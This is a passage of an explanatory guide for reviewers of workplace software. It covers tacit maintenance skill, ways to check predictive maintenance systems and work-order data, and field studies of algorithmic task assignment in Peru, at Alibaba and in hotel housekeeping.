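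Even so, Klein and MacGregor found the cues behind such quick decisions particularly hard to obtain. Interviewees may also misremember, and they enjoy telling the stories they are proudest of. A reviewer should ask each interviewee for one case that went badly, and check the times and actions they report against the work order and any alarm log.

The results can be practical. Interviews with paramedics produced a list of signs by which they recognized heart attack victims, some of them before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. In a separate project in the 1980s, a sponsor was considering whether to build an expert system to do the work of some data analysts, and dropped the idea after reading short case studies of what the analysts did. Expert systems then ran on rules that people had to write by hand, so this example is no guide to what software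 can do now, but it does show that a few well-told cases can change a decision about whether to adopt a system.

### Skill that people guard and skill that nobody looks for

Unlike Xerox's technicians, who shared what they knew with each other, the maintenance workers in Michel Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) kept their knowledge to themselves. Crozier, a French sociologist, studied factories belonging to the state tobacco monopoly, where rules settled almost everything, including who got which post. The main exception was machine breakdowns, which nobody could predict and only the maintenance workers could repair. Production workers therefore depended on the maintenance workers' goodwill, and supervisors didn't understand the machines well enough to overrule them.

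The maintenance workers protected this position by stopping operators from making their own repairs and by relying on personal know-how. The drawings and maintenance instructions had disappeared from the workshops. The factory could not run without the workers' skill, but that skill was unrecorded partly because keeping it that way gave them power. A reviewer who interviewed only them would have concluded that nobody could ever write it down.

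A fairly simple test is to give a qualified outsider the drawings and a day with the machine, then see which faults they still can't fix. The reviewer should also interview the operators who stand beside the machine when it stops. They have seen hundreds of repairs and may disagree with the maintenance crew about how mysterious the work is. Managers have a stake too, because a system that forecasts breakdowns would take some power away from the crew, which may be one reason a manager wants it.

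The opposite mistake is to assume that workers in low-paid jobs have no unrecorded skill. Ken Kusterer's *Know-How on the Job* (1978) describes the working knowledge of people whom employers classed as unskilled, including machine operators in a paper-container factory and bank tellers. Kusterer separates what they needed to know for the routine from what they needed to know to deal with the obstacles that kept interrupting it, such as poor materials, unreliable machines and awkward customers. Training usually covered the routine, and workers learned the rest on the job, largely from colleagues.

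A job grade reflects pay bargaining and formal qualifications as well as skill, so it is a bad way to decide whom to interview. If a new system will schedule cleaners and packers along with electricians, the reviewer should spend time with all of them.

### What workers change when a manager comes past

All of this assumes that people will let the reviewer see how they work. One technician at Xerox made no notes in the official manual because a quality inspector might take them as a sign of non-standard service. He had a separate sheet of repair tips.

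*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) documents the same thing on a much larger scale, at a Chinese factory that was then the second largest producer of mobile phones in the world. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines, and only three managers at the site knew they were researchers. Almost at once, colleagues taught them two ways of doing each task, a quick one and an official one for when a manager or customer came into view.

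| Written rule | What operators did when nobody was watching | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each cover and its bar-code label to the board, then take the boards out again to scan them | Scanned the labels while they were still on the roll and stuck them on the covers in batches | Labels that don't match their boards |
| Wear gloves on both hands | Wore one glove, or cut off the fingertips | Whether bare fingers damage this part |
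| One operator at each station | Added people at busy stations; one student counted 17 people at 13 stations | The real labour time per unit |
| Write each hour's output on the whiteboard | Wrote 240 every hour, whatever the count | The board against the scanner's log |

The bottom two rows matter most to anyone approving a scheduler. Software that took its staffing figures from the official charts would plan for 13 people and leave that part of the line four short, and software trained on the whiteboard would learn from false information. When an important visitor was due, a colleague led the extra workers away to a rest area, so a visitor on a guided tour would have seen staffing that matched the chart.

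The operators earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid their methods because explaining a method took effort and could get an operator into trouble. A former line leader described what happened when workers suggested improvements: "We don't have the kind of data they want." The suggestion boxes on every line were empty.

Bernstein then tested whether being watched held back output. The factory had 16 similar lines making data cards for computers, each with a day and a night crew, for a total of 32 crews. He chose two lines at random and hung a curtain around each, which gave privacy to four crews and left 28 for comparison. The experiment lasted five months. Average output, in defect-free units per hour, changed as follows:

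- curtained crews: from 216.0 to 240.0
- other crews: from 219.1 to 218.2

The gain relative to the other crews is therefore

(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 units per hour

or about 11.5% of where the curtained crews began. Bernstein's headline figure is an improvement of as much as 10–15%. His statistical models give anything from 14.5 to 24.9 units, or roughly 7% to 12%, depending on how they allow for differences between lines and days. The most cautious one treats each crew's whole record before and after the curtain as a single comparison. It puts the gain at 21.2 units, with a margin of error that stretches from about 2 to 40. So the curtain very probably helped, but with only four crews behind it, its size is uncertain.

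Bernstein doesn't think output rose simply because the crews enjoyed the attention. The night shift believed that the curtain was for the day shift, yet its output rose even more than the day shift's. The crews swapped shifts about once a month, however, which weakens this argument. The fact that the improvement lasted for five months is more persuasive. He could not take the curtains down again to see whether output fell, because the busy season had begun and the product was then replaced.

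The experiment also doesn't measure the value of the hidden methods separately. Operators credited the gain about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out new ideas, and being free of interruptions and the need to hide. And counting defect-free units at the factory would not reveal a shortcut that made a device fail a year later.

Some kinds of observation don't slow people down. Bernstein cites a study of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when a quick colleague could see them. The harm seems to come from being watched by someone who may punish departures from the rules, and a reviewer who arrives with a manager looks like such a person. In a later review of research, *Making transparency transparent*, Bernstein points out that cameras and wearable trackers now extend observation far beyond occasional inspections. Visiting without the manager therefore won't help much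 if workers are still wearing trackers that report what they do.

Orr and Crowfoot's approach in Denver is a better model for a reviewer than the students' undercover work. A reviewer can't copy that work, and workers who discovered the deception could refuse to help with anything afterwards. In Denver, the organizers decided at the outset that the technicians would keep any time the radios saved. Managers agreed not to listen in, and Orr still had to repeat this assurance many times. The equivalent for a software review is a written agreement, made with the workers' representatives before the first visit. It should specify who sees the notes, that they contain no names, and that nothing in them or in the tracking data from those days can lead to discipline. It should also specify what the reviewer will do on seeing an immediate danger, because the reviewer can't stay silent about that.

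### How far a few ethnographies generalize

Actual work differs from prescribed work in many settings. *Maintenance and Its Knowledges* (Denis, Florentin and Pontille, 2023) reviews studies of building maintenance at an American university, phone repair in Kampala and Dhaka, and car mechanics who judge parts by touch, sound and smell. Improvisation recurs across these studies, so workers in any maintenance department very likely improvise too.

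But these studies can't show how much improvisation is worth in a new workplace. Ethnographers tend to choose settings where they expect to find something interesting, and a study that found everyone following the manual with good results would interest few readers. Orr notes that most service calls are fairly routine for most technicians. If that holds elsewhere, software could schedule most jobs well and still do badly on the few where experience matters, so its average performance across all jobs might hide the problem.

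The details apply even less well to other workplaces. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines* (Orr, 2006), a reply to his readers, Orr insists that the technicians' learning, stories and community all derive from the work and make no sense without it. Copier technicians told stories because they worked alone on unpredictable machines that the manual covered badly. In a plant with stable machines and a good manual, a reviewer may find few stories and have no reason to worry. The Xerox case still gives reviewers a list of things to look for: machines that people run outside their design limits, users who cause faults, workers who consult each other, and private notes.

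### What a reviewer can do in two weeks

Short visits can reveal some of the skill that records leave out. For *Understanding the Role of Supportive Tools in Repair*, Jain, Gatare and colleagues (2025) spent four Sundays, five hours each, at a British repair café, where volunteers mend appliances, and interviewed three experts. They learned, for example, that one repairer could tell which part of a familiar type of radio had failed from the one light that still came on. They also saw two experts disagree about whether to take a device apart immediately or look at it first. Twenty hours was not enough to show which of them was right, and the paper has no figures on whether the repairs lasted.

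Ten working days might reasonably go like this:

- Days 1 and 2: settle the agreement on confidentiality, read the procedures, and pick two or three contrasting crews.
- Days 3 to 6: go out with them, including one night or weekend shift.
- Days 7 and 8: hold four to six critical decision interviews, with at least one newer worker for comparison.
- Day 9: trace the jobs and incidents through the records.
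- Day 10: take the findings to the workers, then to the dispatcher and the managers, and note where they disagree.

The reviewer interviews workers because watching them can miss skills that are rarely needed. If a skill matters on 1 job in 20, a reviewer who watches 30 jobs has a 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, chance of seeing it at least once. If it matters on 1 job in 100, the chance falls to 26%. An experienced worker may have handled thousands of jobs and can describe the rare ones in an interview.

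For the same reason, two weeks won't establish how common a practice is or how much it saves. The reviewer should aim to finish with a short list of claims that somebody could later prove wrong. One such claim might read: "On intermittent signal faults, two of the technicians also check the next junction box for damp. The work order has no field for this. If it helps, signals they repair should fail less often over the following 90 days than similar signals repaired by others."

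## Checking a predictive maintenance system

Testing a claim like the one about damp junction boxes requires work orders that reliably show who repaired which signal and when it next failed. Predictive maintenance systems depend on the same work orders, as well as on their sensors. A good way to check such a system is to follow each of a few dozen alarms, including some false ones, from the sensor to the technician and back into the records.

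| Link in the chain | What to check |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading | What changes the reading besides wear, such as cold weather or a recent service, and how often readings are missing |
| Threshold or model | How many of last year's alarms led to a real fault, how many faults came without an alarm, and who chose the cut-off |
| Estimate of remaining useful life | How often a part failed sooner than forecast, and whether the warning left time to order a replacement |
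| Ticket | What sets the priority, and what happens when an alarm clears by itself |
| Technician | Whether the work order has room for what the crew found as well as what they did, including "no fault" |
| Return to the data | Whether the crew's findings reach the developers and change the threshold or the training data |

At the first link, a reading may reveal very little about the cause of a fault. A high control current in one of the Zurich switches could mean a lack of oil or an object in the way. Commercial products still use this kind of measurement. KONUX's *From compliance-driven visits to reliability‑based decisions* (2025), a vendor's case study, describes one that checks the electrical current for signs of a fault each time a switch moves.

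### How many false alarms are worth having

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a missed failure of a computer-controlled machine tool costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500. Leaving aside the cost of the repair itself, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of failure, p, satisfies

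p × 25,000 > (1 − p) × 500

which means any p above about 2%. An employer with these costs should tolerate up to 50 wasted visits for each failure prevented.

Suppose ten machines are going to fail, each missed failure costs $25,000, and each false alarm costs $500. System A catches nine of the failures and raises 100 false alarms, so its mistakes cost $75,000. System B catches seven and raises 10 false alarms, so its mistakes cost $80,000. B's vendor could still truthfully advertise that 41% of its alarms are real, compared with 8% for A. But if a false alarm costs more than about $556, B's mistakes cost less than A's. The reviewer should find out where the figure for a false alarm came from and whether it includes everything the crew has to do in response.

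Such a figure can leave out the judgment operators use to sort warnings. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a case, first published in 2020, from the chassis division of a German car manufacturer. Every warning required an inspection on site, and many of the early warnings were false, so the operators pooled the warnings and decided which were urgent. If the employer had counted only the inspections that followed, the system would have looked more accurate than it was, because the operators had already filtered its output. On a railway, a false alarm also sends people onto the tracks, often while trains are running.

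### Checking a forecast of remaining useful life

A reviewer can check a forecast of remaining useful life against the actual number of days only if the part runs until it fails. If a crew replaces a bearing on day 20 of a 30-day forecast, nobody finds out when it would have failed. An employer that follows the forecasts more closely therefore has fewer failures to test them against.

The reviewer can ask for the system's results on failures from before it went live, and for an inspection of the parts that crews have removed since. If most of those parts show little wear, the forecasts are probably too pessimistic. The employer could also let a few cheap machines run past the forecast date if their failure would endanger nobody.

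An average error is a poor summary of a system's forecasts because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If one bearing fails 25 days earlier than forecast and another would have lasted 25 days longer, the average error is zero, even though the first failure caused a breakdown and the second bearing was replaced 25 days too early.

Different models may also fit the past failures about equally well but give different forecasts for a particular machine. This is called predictive multiplicity, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure it for maintenance. A reviewer can estimate it roughly by asking the developer to retrain the model on several samples of the data and show the forecasts for the same ten machines. If the estimated time to failure for one pump ranges from 12 to 60 days, a ticket that lists 31 days is far too precise.

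### What work orders get wrong

Even a well-chosen model needs records of what failed and when. *The Impact of Data Quality on Maintenance Work Order Analysis* (Conte, Bolland and colleagues, 2021), a study at NIST, the US standards agency, examined ten years of work orders for heating and ventilation equipment in laboratories and offices. People opened jobs throughout the working week, but 19,597 of the 21,107 closures, or about 93%, fell on a Friday. Staff were evidently closing the week's jobs in batches.

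Subtracting the opening date from the closing date therefore partly measures an office routine. To correct for this, Conte and colleagues assumed that each job ended sometime between the previous date on which anyone had closed jobs and its own recorded closing date. This reduced the median duration from 14 days to 9 or 10. The true figure is unknown, but the correction is reasonable and large enough to affect a scheduler that learns from job times.

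Conte and colleagues also tested the effect of missing records by deleting some. Deleting records at random made the monthly averages less certain but left them roughly right. When they deleted the rarest kinds of job first, the averages drifted in no consistent direction. They consider this second pattern more realistic, since technicians may leave a form incomplete when the drop-down menu has no entry for an unusual fault. Experience probably matters most for unusual faults, so the missing records may well be those of the most skilled work, and collecting more records of ordinary jobs won't replace them.

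The paper suggests some checks that need only a spreadsheet:

- Count openings and closures by day of the week.
- Count how often each priority level appears. If nearly every job has the same one, it is probably the default.
- Look for jobs that lasted no time at all, or that ended before they began.
- Compare planned cost with actual cost. If the two columns match throughout, somebody may have copied one into the other.

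Hodkiewicz and Ho (2016), in *Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis*, found more basic problems in records of heavy mobile equipment from several organizations. Entries for the location of the fault, the way the part failed and the action taken were frequently missing or wrong. Hodkiewicz and Ho showed that an analyst could make such records usable by drawing on the free-text comments, knowledge of how the site did its maintenance, and the machine's stage of life. But engineers often don't document their cleaning decisions, so a reviewer should ask for the cleaning rules in writing.

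One rule to look for is how the developer interprets words such as "replace". *An ontology for maintenance activities and its application to data quality*, by Hodkiewicz, Woods and colleagues, sets out to check terms of this kind. A new bearing starts its life from zero, unlike a regreased one, so a model that confuses the two will misjudge the remaining life of both.

Software now does more of the data cleaning. A few years ago, *Technical Language Processing*, by Brundage, Sexton and colleagues, described work orders as largely unused because of their messy text and unreliable codes. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) uses a language model to draw up failure codes from an international standard and assign them to work orders. When confidence in a match is low, the system generates new codes.

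Blank fields are harder to repair than cryptic comments, because a language model may work out the cause from a cryptic comment but can't recover work that nobody wrote down. *Plant Memory* (2026) tests its software on artificial records that imitate one plant's data, including its abbreviations and truncated text. The root cause is filled in for only about half of the breakdowns and a fifth of the other failures. Those proportions come from a simulation and don't measure industry as a whole, but a reviewer can easily calculate the equivalent for the workplace in question.

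### The pumps that someone greases by ear

Suppose a company has 100 identical pumps at each of two sites. At the first site, a technician listens to the bearings on his rounds and adds grease when one sounds dry. This takes a minute, so he doesn't open a work order. The first site has 2 failures a year and the second has 10.

The model's data cover each pump's type, age, running hours, location and failures. Only the location distinguishes the two groups, so the model associates the first site with low risk and recommends fewer visits there. If the technician greases the pumps during those visits, following the recommendation removes the cause of the low risk.

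Developers usually check a model's accuracy by training it on part of the past data and testing it on the rest, but this would not catch the mistake. The model would correctly forecast 2 failures at one site and 10 at the other, because the technician was still greasing the pumps when the company collected the test data. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) similarly argues that developers of medical models should focus less on predictive performance and more on how a model changes treatment and outcomes.

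This mistake can be expensive. Suppose a visit costs $100, and the company cuts visits to the first site from monthly to quarterly. That saves 800 visits, or $80,000, a year. At $25,000 per failure, four extra failures would more than cancel the saving. If failures rose to 10, the company would lose $120,000 a year overall.

Before anyone concludes that the greasing works, the claim needs as much checking as the software does. If the pumps at both sites were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 10 would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. And real sites are never identical. The first might have cleaner water or a lighter load. Some records would help to tell these explanations apart:

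| Record | What to expect if the greasing prevents failures | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grease issued by the stores | More grease per pump at the first site | It confirms that he greases the pumps, but not that this helps |
| Bearings from failed pumps | More dry bearings at the second site | There are only about 12 failures a year to inspect |
| Vibration before and after his rounds | Smoother running after he adds grease | Smoother running may not mean a longer life |
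| Failures while he is on leave | More failures at the first site | A few weeks is too short to tell |

Although the last of these costs nothing, six weeks without a failure would prove very little. Even if failures rose at once to the second site's rate, a six-week absence would produce only 1.15 failures on average, and about a third of the time it would produce none.

A trial would give a better answer. The company could choose 50 pumps at random from the second site and have the technician grease them by ear, leaving the other 50 as they are. This tests the skill without taking care away from pumps that already get it. Because failures are rare, a year may be too short. The company might see 1 failure among the greased pumps and 5 among the rest, but a gap that wide would occur about one time in five even if the greasing did nothing. With three years of data, or three times as many pumps,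 the company would expect 3 failures against 15 at the same rates, which would be hard to explain by chance. If the company can't wait that long, vibration readings should show sooner whether the greasing has an effect.

Statistical methods can correct for the bias from past maintenance if the records include the reasons for it. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) used data from more than 4,000 maintenance contracts to estimate how many failures each machine would have with more or less servicing. The study simulated the outcomes because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different schedule. Its method produced schedules that cost 7% more than the ideal, compared with 11% for a similar method that ignored the bias and 24% for a single schedule applied to every machine.

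Those results don't extend to the pumps. In the simulation, both the amount of maintenance and its results depended on recorded characteristics of the machine, so there was no equivalent of the unrecorded grease. Vanderschueren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test from the data alone whether such a hidden cause exists. They recommend asking the people who made the maintenance decisions whether the data include everything they took into account. For the pumps, that means asking the technician, "What makes you stop at a pump?"

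### Patients who looked safe because of their treatment

Medical researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, when a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of its models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than the rest. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they did better than average. Sending them home because of that pattern would have put them in danger.

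The team noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules that a person could read. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could inspect this way. The team decided not to use them on patients, because the networks had surely learned the asthma rule too and might contain similar rules that nobody had found.

The problem is harder to spot with the pumps. Asthma was a field in the data, and any doctor could see that the rule was wrong. A maintenance model would show only that the first site has a low risk, which looks sensible. Being able to read the model helps only if someone asks why that site does so well.

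Training the model only on untreated cases can introduce bias because, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment*, untreated people usually differ from treated people in other ways. They also describe the opposite error, in which treatment appears to raise risk. A New Zealand heart disease model put one woman's risk at 11% with blood pressure medicine and 8% without it, most likely because doctors prescribe the medicine to people who are already at higher risk. In the same way, if a workshop services its worst machines most often, its records may make servicing look harmful.

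A follow-up from 2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, describes a sign of hidden treatment. Without treatment, risk should rise smoothly as a blood test result worsens, so a sudden jump or dip suggests that doctors treat patients differently on either side of that value. A reviewer could plot a machine's failure rate against its running hours in the same way. A sharp drop just after 10,000 hours probably means that somebody services the machine at that point. The plot would miss the work of the technician at the pumps, though, because he decides when to grease them by how they sound rather than by their running hours.

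### What the diagnostics changed for the Zurich crew

On the Zurich railway, software changed the timing of skilled workers' maintenance. Röhl did fieldwork there in 2017, on the tracks and in signal boxes, control rooms and meetings. People had once reported most faults, but by then most tickets came from automatic messages.

Harry, the veteran who knew about the recent service at Thalwil, thought the diagnostics caused more problems than they solved. He believed that crews used to have enough time to keep the switches reliable, and that the railway would have done better to hire more people. He may be right, but he had a stake in the answer, and Röhl gives no figures on breakdowns that could settle the question. Röhl does accept that the diagnostics reduced some of the more severe consequences of switch failures, but they also led to earlier and more frequent call-outs.

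Most of Harry's colleagues considered a job finished once the system reported that the fault had gone. The railway gave them a reason to do so, because a second system added up the delay each fault caused to trains at all the following stations and charged the total to the department responsible for the broken component. If the total reached 250 minutes, the technicians had to write a report.

This rewards quick fixes. Three quick repairs of the same fault, each causing 100 minutes of delay, won't trigger a report, but one thorough repair causing 260 minutes will. Faults on rarely used tracks got lower priority because they delayed nobody. The measurements Harry took after his shift earned no credit because the delays they prevented never entered the system. The benefit went to whoever had the next job, as it did when Orr's technicians solved copier faults.

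The delay figures also needed correcting. Röhl watched a technician called Matthias work through a spreadsheet, reassigning delays to the departments that had caused them, such as track builders who had damaged a signal overnight. The software had once assigned his department a delay caused by a train driver who wasn't ready. A reviewer should ask whether a model was trained on the original figures or on ones that someone like Matthias had corrected, though each department also had an interest in moving blame elsewhere. The reviewer could also count how many switches needed another ticket within 90 days and report that number alongside the delay minutes.

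Röhl concludes that the new systems changed when the technicians used their skill but did not remove it. They used it before a breakdown to judge which alarms could wait, and afterwards to correct the records and argue about causes. He adds that their skill may be less useful in these tasks than at the faulty switch itself.

His conclusion is convincing for an experienced crew working with a fairly simple threshold, but it leaves open what happens to recruits who never learn to decide for themselves when a switch needs attention. The operators in the German car plant similarly worried that a supervisor in charge of many automated workstations would lack the experience that comes from maintaining the equipment every day.

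Herrmann's second case, a pump manufacturer he first wrote about in 2023, suggests that an employer can plan for this shift. The company combined fixed thresholds with machine learning that looked for unusual readings. Electricians and other specialists evaluated the results with data analysts, who met the developers every week to improve the system. But the case doesn't include figures on whether the pumps failed less often.

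### Does predictive maintenance reduce failures and costs?

The diagnostics may have annoyed the Zurich technicians and still saved the railway money. The industry promises large savings. *Risk or Replace* (2026), a mathematical paper on when to replace worn parts, repeats 2024 estimates from Siemens that full adoption of maintenance based on a machine's condition could cut maintenance costs at Fortune 500 companies by 40% and save them more than $600 billion a year. Siemens sells such systems, and its figures are projections rather than measured savings.

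The same percentage cut in maintenance costs would also save much more in some industries than in others. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) puts maintenance at between 15% and 60% of the cost of the goods produced. A 40% cut would therefore lower production costs by 6% at the low end of that range and 24% at the high end.

*IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports that average downtime fell from 14 hours per machine per month to 5, or by about 64%, after several industrial test sites introduced sensors and a predictive model. This measured result is better evidence than a forecast, but it compares downtime before and after deployment, over only three months. Companies may buy such a system after a bad spell, when downtime would probably have fallen anyway, and fitting the sensors gives engineers a reason to look closely at every machine. A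 comparison with similar machines that got their sensors later would show how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

Some projects take a long time to produce anything that could be measured in this way. In *Generative mechanisms of AI implementation*, Stohr, Ollig and colleagues followed two German projects through interviews in 2018 and 2019. Four medium-sized engineering companies took part in one project and finished with working prototypes, which only some of them developed further. The other project, at a car manufacturer, had several prototypes by January 2020. The tools have improved since then, but a buyer should still ask whether a vendor's reference customers use the product every day or are only trying it out.

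Together, these results make a real reduction in downtime plausible, but an employer can't tell from them how large its own reduction will be. The employer also needs to count the cost of extra call-outs like those Röhl observed. If an hour of downtime costs $200, cutting 9 hours a month saves $1,800 per machine. If each false alarm costs $500, three a month would reduce that saving to $300, and four would turn it into a $200 loss.

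## Checking a system that assigns tasks and shifts

Mistakes are harder to spot in software that assigns workers to jobs than in software that predicts which machines need maintenance, because somebody usually finishes the job anyway, only later or less well. Before looking at performance figures, a reviewer should ask whether the system treats workers as interchangeable, who matched people to jobs before, and what that person knew.

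An evaluator can test whether the system treats workers as interchangeable by taking a finished schedule from a past week and swapping the jobs of a veteran and a newcomer who have the same certificates and hours. The vendor then rescores the schedule. If the score stays the same, the software does not distinguish between the two people. The test also works on shift rosters, by moving the veteran from nights to days and the newcomer from days to nights.

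The old assignments may have come from a manager, a dispatcher, a seniority rule or the workers themselves. If workers took the next job from a pile, nobody was matching jobs to workers, so the new software has no matching to replace. If a person did the matching, the reviewer should watch that person do it for a day, list what they used, and mark which items are already in a database. Software can fail to reproduce a good match even when the relevant facts are on record.

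### An optimizer against managers in Peru

In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a large backlog of legal cases against firms. Team leaders had always assigned cases at their own discretion, often unevenly, and the agency built an optimizer to assign them instead. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compares the two methods in a field experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

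The optimizer first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. A random draw within each economic sector then determined which analysts kept their lists. The agency deleted the other lists and asked managers to assign the same cases as they saw fit. Analysts received their lists in August and September, and the agency wanted all cases finished by December 31.

| | Managers' lists | Optimizer's lists |
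|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 39 | 56 |
| Cases | 572 | 833 |
| Cases rated complex | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| Cases finished by December 31 | 44.1% | 37.8% |

The raw gap is 6.3 points, but the two groups had different mixes of sectors. The gap is 4.3 points after adjusting for sector and for some target dates that the software also produced. It is 5.0 points, or about 42 of the optimizer's 833 cases, after also adjusting for each case's complexity and the analyst's experience, caseload and other characteristics. The paper compares this gap with a rate of 40.4% for the managers' group, but 40.4% is the average for both groups together.

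The 4.3-point estimate is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4.5. The 5-point estimate is more precise, but its margin still runs from a loss of 10 points to no change. Ferreira and Cermeño León also simulated 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts to the two groups, and about 7% produced a gap at least as large. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The finding is more credible because the researchers had registered a prediction that the optimizer would raise on-time completion.

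The experiment may also have overstated how well the managers did. They had 39 analysts to consider instead of 95, so they could give each one more thought. The agency also cancelled seven of the 46 lists in the managers' group before distributing them, but two of the 58 in the optimizer's. If the cancelled lists belonged to slow analysts, the managers' results would look better than they should, although the analysts who remained were similar in age, caseload and share of new staff.

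In a separate test, the software calculated a target completion date for every case but displayed it for only some, chosen mostly at random. Displaying the date raised on-time completion by about 4 points, though this estimate is roughly as uncertain as the estimated loss from the optimizer. The benefit was 5.3 points on the managers' lists and 0.5 on the optimizer's, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

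Analysts may also have done the dated cases first and let the others wait. Analysts in the optimizer's group were randomly assigned to see dates on all cases or on half of them, and seeing more dates did not detectably change the share of cases finished. Still, a target date is easy to add and doesn't interfere with anyone's choice of analyst.

### Why the managers' lists may have done better

The optimizer was cruder than its name suggests. Within each sector, it shuffled the cases at random and split them evenly among the analysts. For each analyst i, it then chose cases from that random pile so as to

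maximize the sum of v(j) × x(j)

subject to the sum of d(j) × x(j) ≤ H(i)

where v(j) is the value of finishing case j, d(j) is the planned number of days, H(i) is the analyst's available time, and x(j) is 1 if the case goes on the list. A further limit capped the number of cases. The software repeated all this for 100 different shuffles and kept the one with the most cases scheduled to finish by the end of the year.

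The planned days depended on the sector and complexity of the case but not on who handled it. Unlike the scheduler in the Ana and Ben example, this one had a field for difficulty, but it had no term for which analysts were good at difficult cases. Two analysts in the same sector with the same hours could have swapped caseloads without changing the score. The software made lists for about a third of the analysts before the agency had hired them.

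The managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. On their lists, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. On the optimizer's lists, the difference was 3 points, which is consistent with chance. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers knew from daily contact who could handle what, and that the agency finished fewer cases when assignments no longer matched analysts to cases in this way.

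The evidence that the broken link caused the loss is weaker. If the broken link was the cause, the loss should fall mainly on complex cases. The extra loss on those cases was between 7 and 11 points in three versions of the calculation. It just reached the weakest conventional level of significance in two of them and missed it in the third. The loss was also not significantly larger for experienced analysts, and they did not finish more of their cases on time once the calculation allowed for other characteristics.

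A direct test would check whether experienced workers finished complex cases faster than new workers did, but that comparison isn't in any of the paper's tables. Perhaps managers followed up more on the cases they had picked themselves. The optimizer's even workloads don't seem to explain the loss, which was about the same in teams with even and uneven workloads.

Some of the information the managers used was also in the agency's files, which included each analyst's years of experience and the agency's complexity rating for every case. A rule that sends complex cases to analysts with five or more years' experience would take one more constraint, at least for current staff. Other things the managers may have known, such as who writes well and who is reliable under a deadline, were not in the data. An employer should add the experience rule first and then see whether managers still do better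 than the system.

The Peruvian result does not justify keeping algorithms out of all skilled work. In *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work* (2024), Amaya and Holweg followed four business areas of a multinational energy firm, including maintenance, for two years. Skilled tasks improved too, generally by more when the firm redesigned the whole process than when it automated a single step. But they studied how people do the work, not who should be assigned it.

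### A warehouse where workers preferred the algorithm

Algorithmic assignment looked much better in a 2019 experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studied pickers, who walk among the shelves collecting ordered goods. Half received their lists from a machine and half from a person. Over 15 days, the machine group worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, which typically means that the average picker in the machine group gave a higher rating than five in six pickers in the other group.

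The same rule produced the lists for both groups, so only the apparent source differed. The experiment therefore measured how workers respond to an algorithm, not whether the algorithm is better at matching people to work.

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the experiment had only 50 pickers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile. The person handing out lists was as new to them as the machine, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of that person. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't rule out dislike as an explanation.

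The Alibaba and Peru results don't conflict. In Peru, the optimizer changed who got which case, the cases differed greatly in difficulty, and a completed case took nearly three months on average. At Alibaba, a list had about 20 items, and the researchers made sure that neither group got harder lists, so little could be lost by matching workers to lists poorly. The Peru study had no data on whether the analysts thought the optimizer was fairer, but if they did, that didn't make up for whatever slowed them down.

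The Alibaba result suggests that output may rise during a pilot of scheduling software because workers consider the process fairer, even if the software matches workers to tasks no better. To separate the effect of perceived fairness from that of better matching, the employer could deliver every task list through the same app but have a dispatcher make half of them.

Workers may also accept software that hands out lists but object to software that scores how fast they finish. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon's warehouses, based on workers' online communities and 16 interviews. The warehouses' tracking system combines productivity rates with barcodes on products and workers' badges. Its record of the labour differed from the labour people had put in, and someone had to sort out the difference. Workers also resisted the tracking with what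 they called "tricks".

Sixteen interviews can't show how large or common these discrepancies are, but a scheduler that plans from such rates will carry them into its schedules. The tricks don't necessarily harm the employer. Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play to beat their quotas. Those games made dull work bearable and raised output.

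### Hotel housekeepers and the order of the rooms

Housekeepers used to get a paper list of rooms and choose their own route. Apps such as HotSOS Housekeeping, from the travel technology company Amadeus, now rank the rooms by checkouts, early arrivals and VIP status. In Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper in Las Vegas, said the app sometimes sent her on 20-minute trips through the hotel with a heavy cart.

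The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE asked more than 100 housekeepers to log their assignments. One housekeeper had five rooms on one floor and six on another, so she needed to change floors only once. The app had her alternate between the floors four times and switch wings three more times. This example is at least three years old. UNITE HERE (2023) gave it to the US Senate, and Aramayo (2025) repeated it in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*. The union chose the example and gave no average, so it shows that an app can produce a bad route but not how often this happens.

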